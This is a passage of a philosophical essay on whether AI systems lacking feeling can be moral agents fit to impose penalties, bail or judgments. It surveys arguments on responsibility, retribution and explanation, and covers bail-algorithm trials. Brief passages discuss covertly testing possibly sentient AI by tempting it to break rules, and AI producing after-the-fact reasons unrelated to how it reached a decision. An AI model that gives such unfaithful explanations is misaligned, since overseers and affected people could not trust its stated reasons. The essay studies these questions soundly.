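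Whether having a moral concept requires feeling may depend on the concept. Semler holds that having a concept means being able to use it appropriately and flexibly, and that equality and democracy can be understood this way without feeling. Véliz's position is strongest for the concept of pain. Some coercive decisions, such as whether a statute permits a deduction, hardly involve pain. It is much more plausible that someone who had never suffered would miss something when deciding whether a penalty is too harsh for a particular person, which plainly does involve it.

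### Does it matter if the behaviour is right?

A functionalist about morality would say that anything that reliably acts like a moral agent is one. One of Véliz's two replies is that programs pursue substitutes for moral reasons. For example, a program instructed not to make people cry would not vaccinate children. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but cases they had not foreseen would remain.

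This objection works well against fixed rules but less well against language-model agents, and it does not apply to a true moral zombie, which behaves as well as we do. Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it. Yet a claimant's unforeseen excuse may well change what a language-model agent does. Véliz could reply that the excuse is just another input to the program. But then a reason differs from an input in that it matters to whoever receives it, so the argument again depends on the claim that nothing matters to a being without feelings.

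Her other reply is practical. If we call machines moral agents, the people who design and use them may escape blame. That may be a good reason not to use the label, but it does not help settle whether a non-sentient moral agent is possible.

### Can we require what we cannot detect?

Gudmunsen rejects the same premise as Semler, but argues from our ignorance of other minds. We do not know which non-humans are conscious, so our judgements about which non-humans are moral agents cannot depend on whether they are conscious. Gudmunsen concludes that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency for non-humans. An earlier version of the argument covered all other minds, but it faced the objection that we have ample evidence that other people are conscious.

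Himma distinguished what moral agency is from how we recognise it, so a condition for agency might exist even if we could never check whether it was met. Gudmunsen answers with an imaginary planet where half of the watery liquid is H2O, the other half is another substance, and nobody can tell them apart. Gudmunsen argues that when the inhabitants say "water", they refer to both, and that "moral agent" likewise cannot exclude unconscious non-humans if we have no way of picking them out.

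The example depends on the inhabitants never finding out, but research on consciousness may yet tell us more about other minds. It also concerns what a word means, whereas anyone deciding who may punish people has to worry about unqualified candidates. If nobody could discover whether a would-be judge had taken bribes, we would still think the job required honesty, and we might hesitate to appoint anyone.

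Gudmunsen has a better point against the zombie example. Someone who thinks that fire requires phlogiston will feel sure that a fireplace without phlogiston cannot contain a fire, but her certainty is no evidence for the theory. Intuitions about zombies may likewise only reflect what people already believe about consciousness. Véliz offers more than an intuition, however, because she explains what feeling is supposed to contribute.

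### Reasons for doubt that do not depend on feeling

Several of Véliz's opponents agree that current systems are not moral agents. Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent must be capable of responding to moral reasons about as well as humans do, and of being responsible for a wide range of actions. A machine might meet the first requirement by deferring to human moral judgements, but then it would not be responsible for its conclusions. Gudmunsen thinks designed systems are generally not autonomous enough to be responsible, although some special kinds of design might avoid the problem, and suggests that artificial moral agents would be more likely to arise through simulated evolution.

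Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares designing a machine to covertly manipulating a person. If X secretly implants in Y the beliefs and desires that lead Y to harm Z, Y does what he wants but is not responsible, because X determined what Y would want. A machine's designers are in much the same position as X. Adding randomness does not make the machine responsible, since the designers also chose to make it follow the random result. Letting it rewrite its own code does not make it responsible either, because it would judge each revision by standards that came from the original design.

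Parents and teachers also shape what people want, yet we still hold those people responsible for what they do. Courtenage grants that a design might be general enough to leave a machine sufficiently free, but he does not say how general it must be. This makes his argument hard to apply to language-model agents, whose developers shape their dispositions through training without specifying each choice.

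Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, which they think a bacterium has when it steers towards food. They argue that AI systems operate within pre-programmed objectives, do not set their own goals and cannot critically revise their own values. The point about pre-programmed objectives fits a fixed-rule payments program better than an agent that chooses its own steps. The objection about values is harder to answer. Formosa and colleagues compare current systems to people formed by oppressive socialisation, who act on values that others have imposed on them.

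Formosa and colleagues do not rule out that future systems could have a limited moral agency without consciousness. In James Moor's classification of ethical machines, an "explicit ethical agent" can work out what to do from ethical principles, and a "full ethical agent" also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Véliz thinks that only a full ethical agent could be an explicit one. Formosa and colleagues suggest that a system that combined learning with ethical principles, and handled a wide range of new cases, might be an explicit ethical agent without feeling anything. They therefore question whether deliberation requires consciousness, though they say that they are exploring the consequences of rejecting this premise rather than arguing that it is false.

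They think such a system, if it existed, could be a moral agent without being a moral patient, because it would have no conscious interests. Véliz assumes that every moral agent is also a moral patient. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) complicates both views by arguing that autonomy could give a being moral standing even if nothing could be good or bad for it. He also acknowledges that, on some plausible theories, autonomy requires phenomenal consciousness, which would support part of Véliz's argument.

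### The psychopath

Véliz uses psychopaths to answer the objection that algorithms lack moral agency only because they aren't intelligent enough. Psychopaths have normal intelligence and can report what other people consider right and wrong, but they show no genuine guilt and no apparent sympathy for their victims. She cites Neil Levy and Michael McKenna for the view that psychopaths are not full moral agents because they cannot appreciate moral reasons as moral reasons.

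Psychopaths are also sentient, which seems to be a problem for her view. She replies that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. A moral agent may also need emotions such as guilt and compassion, which only a sentient being can have. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, so they may be less sentient than other people.

This answer is consistent, but it changes what feeling is supposed to contribute. A psychopath knows from experience that pain hurts but lacks concern about other people's pain. Experience of pain therefore does not provide the kind of understanding that moral agency requires, and Véliz has to show that concern for others must itself be felt.

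The case of psychopaths cannot show that moral agency requires feeling, because psychopaths differ from other people in their conduct as well as their feelings. A functionalist can explain their failure as moral agents without mentioning guilt, by saying that they do not respond properly to moral reasons. To separate the two explanations, we would need a moral zombie, someone who reliably took other people's suffering into account but felt nothing.

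Véliz also appeals to the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. This supports her claim that greater intelligence would not by itself make a system moral. But if almost any goal is possible, a system that felt nothing could have the goal of treating people justly. Véliz would deny that it *valued* justice, for the same reason as before.

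### Companies, courts and states

We commonly hold companies, courts and states responsible for what they do, even though none of them feels anything as a body. Courts and states also coerce people every day. Courtenage sets three conditions for responsibility: control over one's actions, an intention to perform them, and knowledge of the harm they will do. A chemicals company that dumps waste in a river can meet all three if it compares the cost of safe disposal with the damage to the river and chooses to dump.

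Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that voting procedures can create a group agent distinct from its members. Suppose, for example, that the law allows three judges to detain a man only if he is dangerous and no milder measure would protect the public.

| | Is he dangerous? | Would milder measures fail? | Should the court detain him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
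| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote only on the outcome, the man goes free. If they vote on the two legal questions and let the answers determine the outcome, the court detains him, although two of the three judges think it should not. The court has then decided to detain him in a sense that most of its members have not.

Courtenage thinks corporate responsibility refutes the view that only conscious beings can be responsible. When a company dumps sewage in a river, we blame the company and boycott its products, even though we know it feels nothing. But as Semler notes, a company's members are conscious. Courtenage reports a similar view from Stephanie Collins, who thinks a responsible agent must be capable of awareness that it will do wrong. A company can meet this condition if some of its members have that awareness, whereas a machine cannot. Véliz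 could also accept corporate responsibility, because someone in the company understands what it is to suffer.

Courtenage's own theory also makes a company's members essential to its responsibility. Companies have designers, as machines do, so on his account they should also be victims of manipulation. He thinks they are not, because their members can revise the company's goals and have free will that its design does not control. Those members are conscious people, so on his theory the company is a poor example of responsibility without consciousness.

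On List's view, software would not have to borrow agency from people in the same way. Courtenage describes List's argument as a functional one, in which software is as responsible as a company if its parts do the same jobs as the company's policies and procedures. Courtenage replies that people are parts of a company, whereas a machine's developers, supervisors and users are only associated with it. A director can change what the board decides today by changing her mind, but a programmer who changes her mind has no effect until she changes the program. The people whose writing was used to train a language model are even further removed, since they take no part in its decisions.

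It makes more sense to treat the software as part of the organisation that uses it. The organisation, which has human members, would then be the moral agent, and the software would not need to be one. But sentient members do not guarantee that an organisation exercises moral judgement, because their ability to feel can improve a decision only if they have some part in making it. The authorities behind the unlawful Australian cancellations employed many people who knew what it is like to worry about money, but none of them had considered whether to cancel. In Semler's terms, the authorities had the capacity for moral agency but did not exercise it in those cases.

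### From blame to use

If Véliz is right that software cannot be a moral agent, it would make no sense to blame or punish a program for a wrongful penalty. She concludes that algorithms are tools, and that human beings are responsible for the tools they create and manage. It does not follow that an agency must not use such a program.

Police use dogs to chase and hold suspects. Dogs are sentient, but they are not usually considered moral agents. People who object to police dogs tend to cite the injuries or the handlers' conduct, and rarely the dog's inability to act for moral reasons. A ban on automated penalties or autonomous weapons does not follow from Véliz's conclusion without the further premise that only a moral agent may make a coercive decision.

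That premise is more plausible for some decisions than for others. On Véliz's account, a psychopathic benefits official is probably not a full moral agent. If he correctly deducts a fixed sum under a clear rule, it would be odd to call the deduction illegitimate because he felt no sympathy. We would have much better reason to object if he had to decide which claimants had suffered enough to be spared a penalty.

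Proving Véliz wrong would not settle the matter in favour of automation, because moral agency alone does not give anyone the right to coerce others. A passer-by, for example, is a moral agent but has no right to fine people.

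## What would change if the system could suffer

If Véliz is right that only a sentient being can be a moral agent, a program that could suffer might seem better qualified to impose penalties. The table tests this idea on five candidates, the last two imaginary. "Deciding alone" means making coercive decisions that nobody else has to approve.

| | Can it suffer? | Can it follow moral reasons? | Can it answer for a decision? | Would we let it decide alone? |
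|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police dog | Yes | No | No | No |
| Infant | Yes | No | No | No |
| Competent human official | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the powers of the office |
| Moral zombie | No | Disputed | It could give reasons, but whether we could hold it responsible is disputed | Disputed |
| Sentient AI | Yes | Depends on its other abilities | Depends on its other abilities | Not merely because it can suffer |

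### Is suffering a qualification?

The capacity to suffer is not enough to qualify anyone to coerce others, since dogs and infants can suffer and neither is qualified. A police dog may choose where to bite, but its handler decides whether to release the dog.

Child soldiers are a better comparison than dogs or infants, which understand very little, because a sentient AI might understand much more. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, notes that child soldiers can make a wide range of decisions, and considered them far more autonomous than any robot of the time. They can obviously suffer, but they do not grasp the full moral significance of killing. For Sparrow, sending them into combat is wrong partly because it leaves decisions about life and death to them. A sentient AI could also be able to make many kinds of decisions but be unqualified to make those about life and death, because it did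 not grasp the full moral significance of killing.

It is harder to tell whether the capacity to suffer is necessary, because every official we now trust with coercive decisions can both suffer and follow moral reasons. Only the imagined zombie can follow moral reasons without being able to suffer. Suppose a tax official retires after twenty years and her doctors discover that she has never felt anything. As with the psychopathic benefits official, we would have little reason to reopen her routine assessments, but more reason to review her decisions about hardship. Some philosophers would add that nobody should judge others without being vulnerable to the same harms.

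Such an official may be impossible. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, assumes that a machine with all the other capacities needed for responsibility would also be conscious, because several of them, such as commiserating with someone, involve experience. In that case, no one could build what the zombie's row describes. If the official is possible, however, there is a further problem of whether the state could have punished her if she had taken bribes.

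### Punishing something that cannot suffer

Being able to give reasons for a decision is different from being accountable for it. An accountable agent is subject to an institution that can demand an account and impose consequences. A zombie could give reasons, but consequences might not matter to it.

Sparrow argues that to hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as a proper target of blame, and therefore of punishment, so we must at least be able to imagine punishing them. If a robot committed a war crime, we could dock any wages it earned, restrain it, send electric shocks to its damage sensors, or destroy it. He thinks these would be punishments only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us. We would also have to feel, if it later turned out to be innocent, that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

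A decision-maker's capacity to suffer matters in coercive decisions for reasons that do not depend on sympathy. An official who could lose her job or her freedom has a personal reason to decide properly, and the people she wrongs can demand that she be punished.

The argument's weak point is the claim that punishment requires suffering. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, describes punishment more broadly, as harm or a "setback to interests". A rich official who is not bothered by a fine has still been punished, and so has a company that pays one. Whether a non-sentient system could be punished then depends on whether it could have interests without feelings, which is disputed.

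### The retribution gap

Danaher is less concerned with whether we can punish robots than with what happens if we want to and cannot do so justly. His argument has five steps:

1. When someone or something causes serious harm, people look for a culprit who deserves punishment.
2. As robots take on more activities, they will cause more harm.
3. Robots are unlikely to have the mental capacities that would make them deserve punishment.
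4. The people who made a highly autonomous robot will often not deserve it either, or not in proportion to the harm.
5. People will therefore want to punish someone when nobody deserves it.

Danaher calls this mismatch the retribution gap. It differs from a lack of anyone to pay compensation, which the law can fix by making someone liable without fault or setting up an insurance fund. The gap arises only with machines that act with considerable independence. He allows that blaming the makers of a simple rule-following robot might be straightforward, so a program like the one that cancelled Australian job seekers' payments is not a good example of the gap.

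Danaher concedes that a strict retributivist, who believes that people should be punished because and only because they deserve it, would see no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. But he worries that people will punish a scapegoat. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, describe his further concern that people whose desire for punishment often goes unsatisfied may lose trust in the rule of law.

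Kneer and Christen also tested how people assign responsibility. They gave 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany a story in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some read that the pilot was human, and others that it was an AI system. Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but on average still rated its moral responsibility above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. They held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The total responsibility they assigned to the general and pilot did not differ significantly between versions.

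This result counts against Sparrow's assumption that people are typically unwilling to hold a machine morally responsible. It is weaker evidence for a retribution gap, because the participants rated responsibility and did not say whether they wanted anyone to suffer. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) asked about punishment directly. Its participants did not believe that punishing an automated agent would achieve retribution or deterrence, but they thought robots and AI systems could learn from their mistakes.

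### What else punishment is for

Retribution is only one purpose of punishment. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that our desire for it is poor evidence that it is justified. He draws on Isaac Wiegman's evolutionary account. Anger makes us feel that a wrongdoer should suffer regardless of the consequences, but we evolved this feeling because punishment had good consequences, such as deterrence. The feeling is therefore no evidence that punishment has any value apart from its consequences. Kraaijeveld accepts that some other argument might still justify retribution. Without one, he thinks we should learn to control the desire, much as we try to control our implicit biases.

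If punishment aims at deterrence and repair, suffering matters much less. Deterrence requires that the prospect of a penalty change what someone does. A system that feels nothing could in principle take that prospect into account, although changing its program would usually be simpler. Repair requires someone who can put things right. A job seeker who lost a month's income needs the money back and a correct record, and the agency can provide both whether or not its software feels remorse.

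Cogley argues in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* that a robot that feels no pain could still be responsive to blame. Human guilt is partly a way of correcting errors, because criticism leads us to see that we chose wrongly and to choose differently next time. Cogley calls the functional equivalent in robots "machine guilt". The robot would need to represent that it had acted wrongly and how serious the wrong was, and to use this information to change its future choices. He thinks that future military robots with machine guilt could be morally responsible, and that whether we would have reason to punish them depends on why we punish people.

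Sparrow could reply that this is only a sophisticated way of debugging. That fairly describes what happens to the robot, but it does not show that victims get less than they are owed. A claimant who wants the agency to stop making the same mistake has reason to be satisfied with machine guilt. She has no such reason if she wants someone punished for what happened to her, and Danaher's evidence suggests that many people will want punishment. He notes that after the 2008 financial crisis there were widespread calls for individual bankers to suffer, and not only for their companies to pay fines.

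### Building a machine in order to punish it

Sparrow thinks that trying to close the gap by building a system that could suffer would defeat the purpose of using robots in war. Armies want robots so that fewer soldiers die, but a robot that could suffer in the way punishment requires would be a "moral person", and its destruction should trouble us as much as a soldier's death.

Zárdai poses a dilemma about autonomous weapons. If they are unlike us, we cannot hold them responsible and should not let them decide whom to kill. If they are enough like us to be responsible, it would be cruel to create them for war. Human soldiers usually have lives before and after their service and their own reasons for joining, but a machine made only to fight would have neither.

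The same objection applies to a benefits agency that bought a sentient system so that claimants would have something to punish. Parents also create beings whom the state may one day punish, but not for that purpose. The agency would also be punishing the system for dispositions its developers had chosen. It could avoid this by punishing the developers or its own managers, who can already suffer.

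### What we would owe the machine

On the most widely held view, a sentient system would be a moral patient, so there would be limits on what its owners could do to it. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, list questions that would arise, including whether destroying the system is comparable to killing an animal, whether it matters if someone switches it off for a while or runs several copies, and whether training it is more like education or brainwashing.

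If a coercive system could suffer, supervising it would be more complicated. An agency that found a serious fault would normally replace the program at once, but deleting a program that could suffer might need more justification than deleting an ordinary one. If the agency ran a thousand copies and one of them wrongly cancelled a payment, punishing all of them would be unjust to most of them, though perhaps not if the copies were a single individual.

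Testing would also be awkward, because tempting an agent to break the rules, to see whether it respects its mandate, works best if the agent believes the task is real. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, count systematic deception among the wrongs that developers could easily commit against such a system while trying to make it safe. Their main example is Emma, an imagined computer emulation of a human brain, whose developers secretly place her in virtual environments to test her. They also discuss confinement, surveillance and the modification of her goals. They recommend delaying the creation of such systems until these problems are resolved, though they do not claim that it is impossible to make them safe without mistreating them.

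Claimants would still have a right to protection from a dangerous official, whether human or machine. Police forces sometimes run undercover tests on their own officers, who can be said to have accepted this when they took the job. That justification would not cover a system that never applied for its job.

### Could it refuse?

Another question is whether anyone may make a sentient system coerce others. Butlin and Lappas report that Steve Petersen thinks it is permissible to create AI systems that are willing servants, while Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza think it is not. If Petersen is right, developers could avoid refusals by training a system to enjoy stopping people's payments. But its willingness would then be evidence only that the training had worked, not that the job was acceptable.

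The capacity to suffer supports only a limited claim to refuse. If a police horse panics in crowds, the harm to the horse is a good reason for its rider to use another. But the horse is not objecting that the police are treating the crowd unjustly. A human official makes that kind of objection when she refuses to cancel a payment because she thinks the cancellation is cruel. To make it, she needs to understand moral reasons, and her superiors ought to consider the content of her objection more than her distress.

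### Moral status without sentience

Some philosophers think a being could have this second kind of claim without being able to suffer. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) base their case on John Rawls's political philosophy, in which a person is anyone with two "moral powers". The first, the capacity for a sense of justice, is roughly the ability to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation. The second, the capacity for a conception of the good, is roughly the ability to form and pursue a view of what is worth doing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so a system that felt nothing could in principle be a person with its own claims on others.

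They do not believe that current AI systems have these powers, or that future ones will develop them by accident. A person also has to exercise the powers over time, so a system that ran for only a few minutes would be a poor candidate for personhood, even if it could suffer during those minutes.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that even if an AI person were sentient, we would wrong it by treating it as *merely* sentient, just as we would wrong a human being by caring only about her pleasure and pain. They are replying to the objection that whether a system can suffer matters most.

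Anyone who finds the idea of non-sentient persons absurd could add sentience to Rawls's definition or abandon the definition, as Lazar briefly proposed in 2023. He and Howells-Whitaker now argue against both. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite deep disagreements about minds and souls, and a sentience requirement would impose one side's answer on everyone. Lazar and Howells-Whitaker also reject giving artificial persons the same rights as human beings, because the two would differ too much in what keeps them in existence and why they cooperate. They tentatively favour recognising artificial persons while rethinking what each kind of person would owe the other.

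Their argument is persuasive as an account of what Rawls's definition requires. It is less clear that a being with no feelings could have a good of its own to pursue. Véliz would deny this for the same reason she denies that algorithms can value anything. If such a being could have a good of its own, it would also have interests that a penalty could set back, and on Danaher's broad definition we could punish it.

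The first moral power, a sense of justice, is also closer to what a fair official needs than the capacity to suffer. A system with a real sense of justice might notice that a cancellation was unjust. But that would also help to make it a person, and an agency could no longer simply order it to carry on. Recognising it as a person would not give it any power over claimants.

### When nobody can tell

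So far we have assumed that we know whether a system is sentient. Butlin and Lappas wrote in 2025 that there seemed to be little reason to believe that any existing system was conscious, but they describe deep disagreement about what comes next. In 2023, Butlin and colleagues took fourteen indicators of consciousness from neuroscientific theories. They found no system with more than a few of them, but thought that developers could probably build systems with each of them using current techniques. They assumed that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects this assumption and thinks that only living things can be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2023 that there was a 25% or greater chance that successors to language models would be conscious within a decade, but he warned against taking the exact number too seriously.

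McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, considers two common responses. One is to take precautions that require little sacrifice for any system with a significant chance of being sentient, and the other is to avoid building any system whose consciousness is uncertain. He objects that we cannot estimate the chance well enough to apply the first rule, and cannot apply the second because we disagree about which cases are uncertain enough. For example, some experts confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models, and others do not.

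McClelland proposes asking instead whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. We can tell that sharks do not experience colour without knowing whether they are conscious, because their eyes cannot distinguish colours. Similarly, a system with no states that function like pleasure or distress is not sentient, whether or not it is conscious. He expects this question to be difficult too, but thinks ordinary research can make progress on it.

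His test is somewhat reassuring about fixed-rule programs, since a list of instructions for counting demerit points contains nothing that looks like distress. It is less reassuring about the robots Cogley has in mind. Cogley supposes that engineers could avoid pain by leaving out the mechanisms that produce it in animals. But machine guilt represents the robot's own act as wrong, and how seriously wrong it is, and Butlin and Lappas mention this kind of evaluative content as a plausible candidate for what makes a conscious state feel good or bad. The feature that would make the robot responsive to blame might therefore also make it suffer if it were conscious.

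If an agency cannot verify that its system is non-sentient, critics should be careful about objecting to the system because it feels nothing. Their objection would depend on that unverified claim, and a company could answer it by announcing that its new model has feelings. Objections to false accusations, or to penalties that the law does not authorise, would apply whether or not the system could suffer.

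Bradley and Saad hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it is a moral patient. That probability would not qualify the system to punish anyone, because even certainty that it could suffer would not be enough. An agency whose system was wrongly stopping payments should therefore switch it off immediately, even if it might be sentient. The agency could keep a copy of the system instead of deleting it, at little cost and without delaying anyone's payment.

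## Whether correct decisions are enough without understanding

Suppose an agency could show that its system stops only the payments the law requires it to stop, and a court could show that its software detains only the people a good judge would detain. Complaints about false accusations would then lose most of their force. Some lawyers think no important objection would remain. Others think a correct decision can still wrong the person it affects if whatever produced it did not understand why it was correct.

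### Judging a judge by its opinions

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes that we decide whether a program is fit to be a judge by what it produces, not how it produces it. His John Henry Test is named after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and ten average human performers carry out the same tasks, such as writing opinions in ten cases, and a panel of experts marks the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It need not be perfect, because the judges it would replace are not perfect either.

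Volokh would have a panel of experts grade opinions on questions of law by how persuasive they are. His AI judge would write an argument for each possible outcome and choose the outcome with the most persuasive argument. If the experts are persuaded, he argues, they believe the result is correct, so they have little basis for saying that the program is bad at judging. He would start by having programs draft opinions for human judges, and would let the programs decide cases once judges regularly adopted the drafts.

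Volokh imagines two such programs. Judge Hal contains the rules of law and instructions for applying them, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. If experts find Robby's opinions more consistent with the law, Volokh thinks it should not matter that only Hal follows rules. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) attributes a similar view to Richard Susskind, who recommends "outcome-thinking". Susskind uses the term "AI fallacy" for the assumption that machines can do human work only by copying how humans do it.

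An opinion can persuade a panel and still be wrong, for instance because it leaves out an awkward precedent. Volokh accepts that expert evaluators have biases and fall for fallacies, but replies that we have no objective measure of good judging and must choose human judges by equally fallible means. He also says findings of fact need a different test. This exception matters a great deal for coercive decisions, because whether an agency may stop a job seeker's payment often depends on whether she was in hospital on the day of her appointment, and a well-written opinion cannot establish that.

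### Bias and noise

Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* that human officials suffer from bias, which is systematic error in one direction, and noise, which is unwanted variation between judgments. With Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, he distinguishes three kinds of noise. The same judge may decide differently after her football team loses, one judge may be harsher in general than another, and two judges may be harsh towards different kinds of defendant. They cite the American asylum system, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%, although the cases had been allocated at random.

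Sunstein claims that algorithms eliminate noise because the same code gives the same answer in identical cases. This is true of fixed rules and most scoring programs. However, language models usually generate text partly at random, so they may produce different decisions in the same case unless their operators prevent it.

A system can also be consistent and always wrong, as Sunstein admits. The Australian payments program applied its outdated rule the same way in every case. Tasioulas adds that some variation is lawful. If a statute allows a sentence of two to four years, two judges can give different sentences for indistinguishable crimes, although the person with the longer sentence may still feel unfairly treated.

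### What happened with bail

Much of the evidence about results comes from American pretrial release decisions. In a lecture on the Blog of the APA, *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), Sunstein relies on a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm that predicted defendants' behaviour from information the judges also had, such as criminal records and current charges. They then simulated what would have happened if the algorithm had made the decisions.

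Such a comparison is difficult because researchers learn how a defendant behaves on release only if a judge releases him. Kleinberg's team relied on two facts: cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the behaviour of those people helps researchers estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

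In the simulation, the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to return to court and 62.7% were arrested again. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones.

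A simulation cannot show how real judges will use an algorithm's advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) described what its authors believed was the first randomised trial of risk scores in criminal justice, in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant on nine facts about age and criminal history and comes with a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

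They counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who then misbehaved, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well if released without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but it can be rewritten:

unnecessary bail = (everyone who would have behaved well) − (those released who did behave well)

The researchers randomly assigned whether the judge saw the score in each case, so the share of people who would have behaved well should be the same with and without it. Subtracting one error rate from the other therefore cancels out this unknown share. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the score did not change the judge's error rate. Following the score automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, largely because the score recommended bail too often. A large language model deciding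 alone also did worse than the judge.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the same assessment in Utah, with 9,855 cases. The judges there were much stricter than the score recommended. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the judge disagreed with the recommendation.

| | Dane County, judge without score | Dane County, judge with score | Utah, judge without score | Utah, judge with score |
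|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stricter than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

In both places, seeing the score brought judges only about six percentage points closer to it. Dyevre (2026) reviews the literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. These findings do not refute Kleinberg, whose algorithm was more sophisticated than a nine-item score sheet. But an agency that buys a tool for its simulated benefits should not expect them if people are free to ignore the tool, and the Dane County results suggest that forcing people to obey it could make decisions worse.

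### Correct by whose standard?

Even a perfect prediction would not settle whether to impose bail. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, and says nothing about whether bail would change it. Suppose that Adam and Ben each have a 40% chance of being arrested again if released. Bail would cut Adam's chance to 10% but make no difference to Ben's. If we count a new crime as a cost of 1 and imposing bail as a cost of 0.2, the expected costs are as follows:

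| | Release | Bail | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | Bail |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 | Release |

Both men would get the same risk score. If we think bail is more harmful and count that harm as a cost of 0.35, we should release Adam too, since bail would then cost 0.45 in total. In Utah, when Imai and colleagues assigned a higher cost to bail, judges did better with the score than without it under a wider range of assumptions.

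In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) ask officials to consider whether human or digital algorithms will work better. That question is sensible once someone has decided what "better" means. Volokh can accept this, because he would let evaluators look for whatever qualities they value. But his test then measures how well a program satisfies the evaluators' values, so defendants may reasonably want to know who chose the evaluators.

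### What the process is for

Tasioulas thinks the law owes people more than good results. He borrows a comparison from Plato's *Laws*. A doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error and leaves without explaining anything. A doctor who treats free citizens discusses the illness with the patient, learns from him, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. The slaves' doctor might often find the right treatment, but he does not treat his patients as people who can reason about their own lives.

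Tasioulas adopts a narrow conception of the rule of law, which requires, among other things, that laws be public, clear and stable, and that officials apply them. He chooses this conception partly because it is the most favourable to software, which is good at consistency. He argues that these requirements mainly protect *rational autonomy*, the capacity to step back from one's desires and habits, weigh the reasons for an action, and act on one's own judgment. Officials who ignore a published rule frustrate the plans of someone who has organised her life around it.

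His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The rule of law exists mainly to respect people's rational autonomy.
2. Respecting it fully requires that officials explain their decisions, answer for them, and reason about the same laws as the people they judge.
3. AI systems lack rational autonomy, so they cannot do all of this.
4. So replacing judges with AI systems loses part of what makes the rule of law valuable, even if every decision matches the law.

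Someone who judges decisions by their results would reject the second premise and say that explanations matter only because they expose mistakes. Tasioulas replies with the example of a litigant who loses her case and thinks the judge was wrong. She may still value that the judge considered her arguments and took responsibility for the decision. Her attitude suggests that people care about more than results, although it might also reflect a belief that such judges usually make fewer mistakes.

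### Four questions about an explanation

Tasioulas raises four questions about explanations from systems that learn from data. The first is whether there is an explanation, since a company may keep its program secret, or its engineers may not know why the program reached a result. If there is one, an ordinary citizen must also be able to understand it.

An explanation may be intelligible and still not justify a decision. Researchers found that a program trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on whether the picture contained snow. It might have classified nearly every photograph correctly, but snow does not make an animal a wolf. The program Lex Machina predicts the outcomes of patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. Its predictions may be very accurate, but a court could not justify a ruling by naming the losing side's law firm. A benefits program that flags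 people because they live in a certain postcode has the same defect, even if most of them are guilty.

Finally, a system might reach its decision in one way and then compose legal reasons that played no part in it. Tasioulas calls this a "fool's gold" version of an explanation, but Volokh accepts it. He says an AI judge should give reasons *supporting* its decision, and is careful not to require that they be the reasons it reached that decision.

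Language models now make the last question the most pressing, because they can produce a clear explanation that cites the statute and addresses the claimant's arguments, and so appear to satisfy the other three requirements. Judges already use such text. *"Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) describes how the English judge Lord Justice Birss asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the answer in his judgment. He knew it was right because he had been about to write the same thing, so the reasons were his own. An official who signs a persuasive draft that she could not have written is not giving her own reasons.

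### Do the stated reasons produce the answer?

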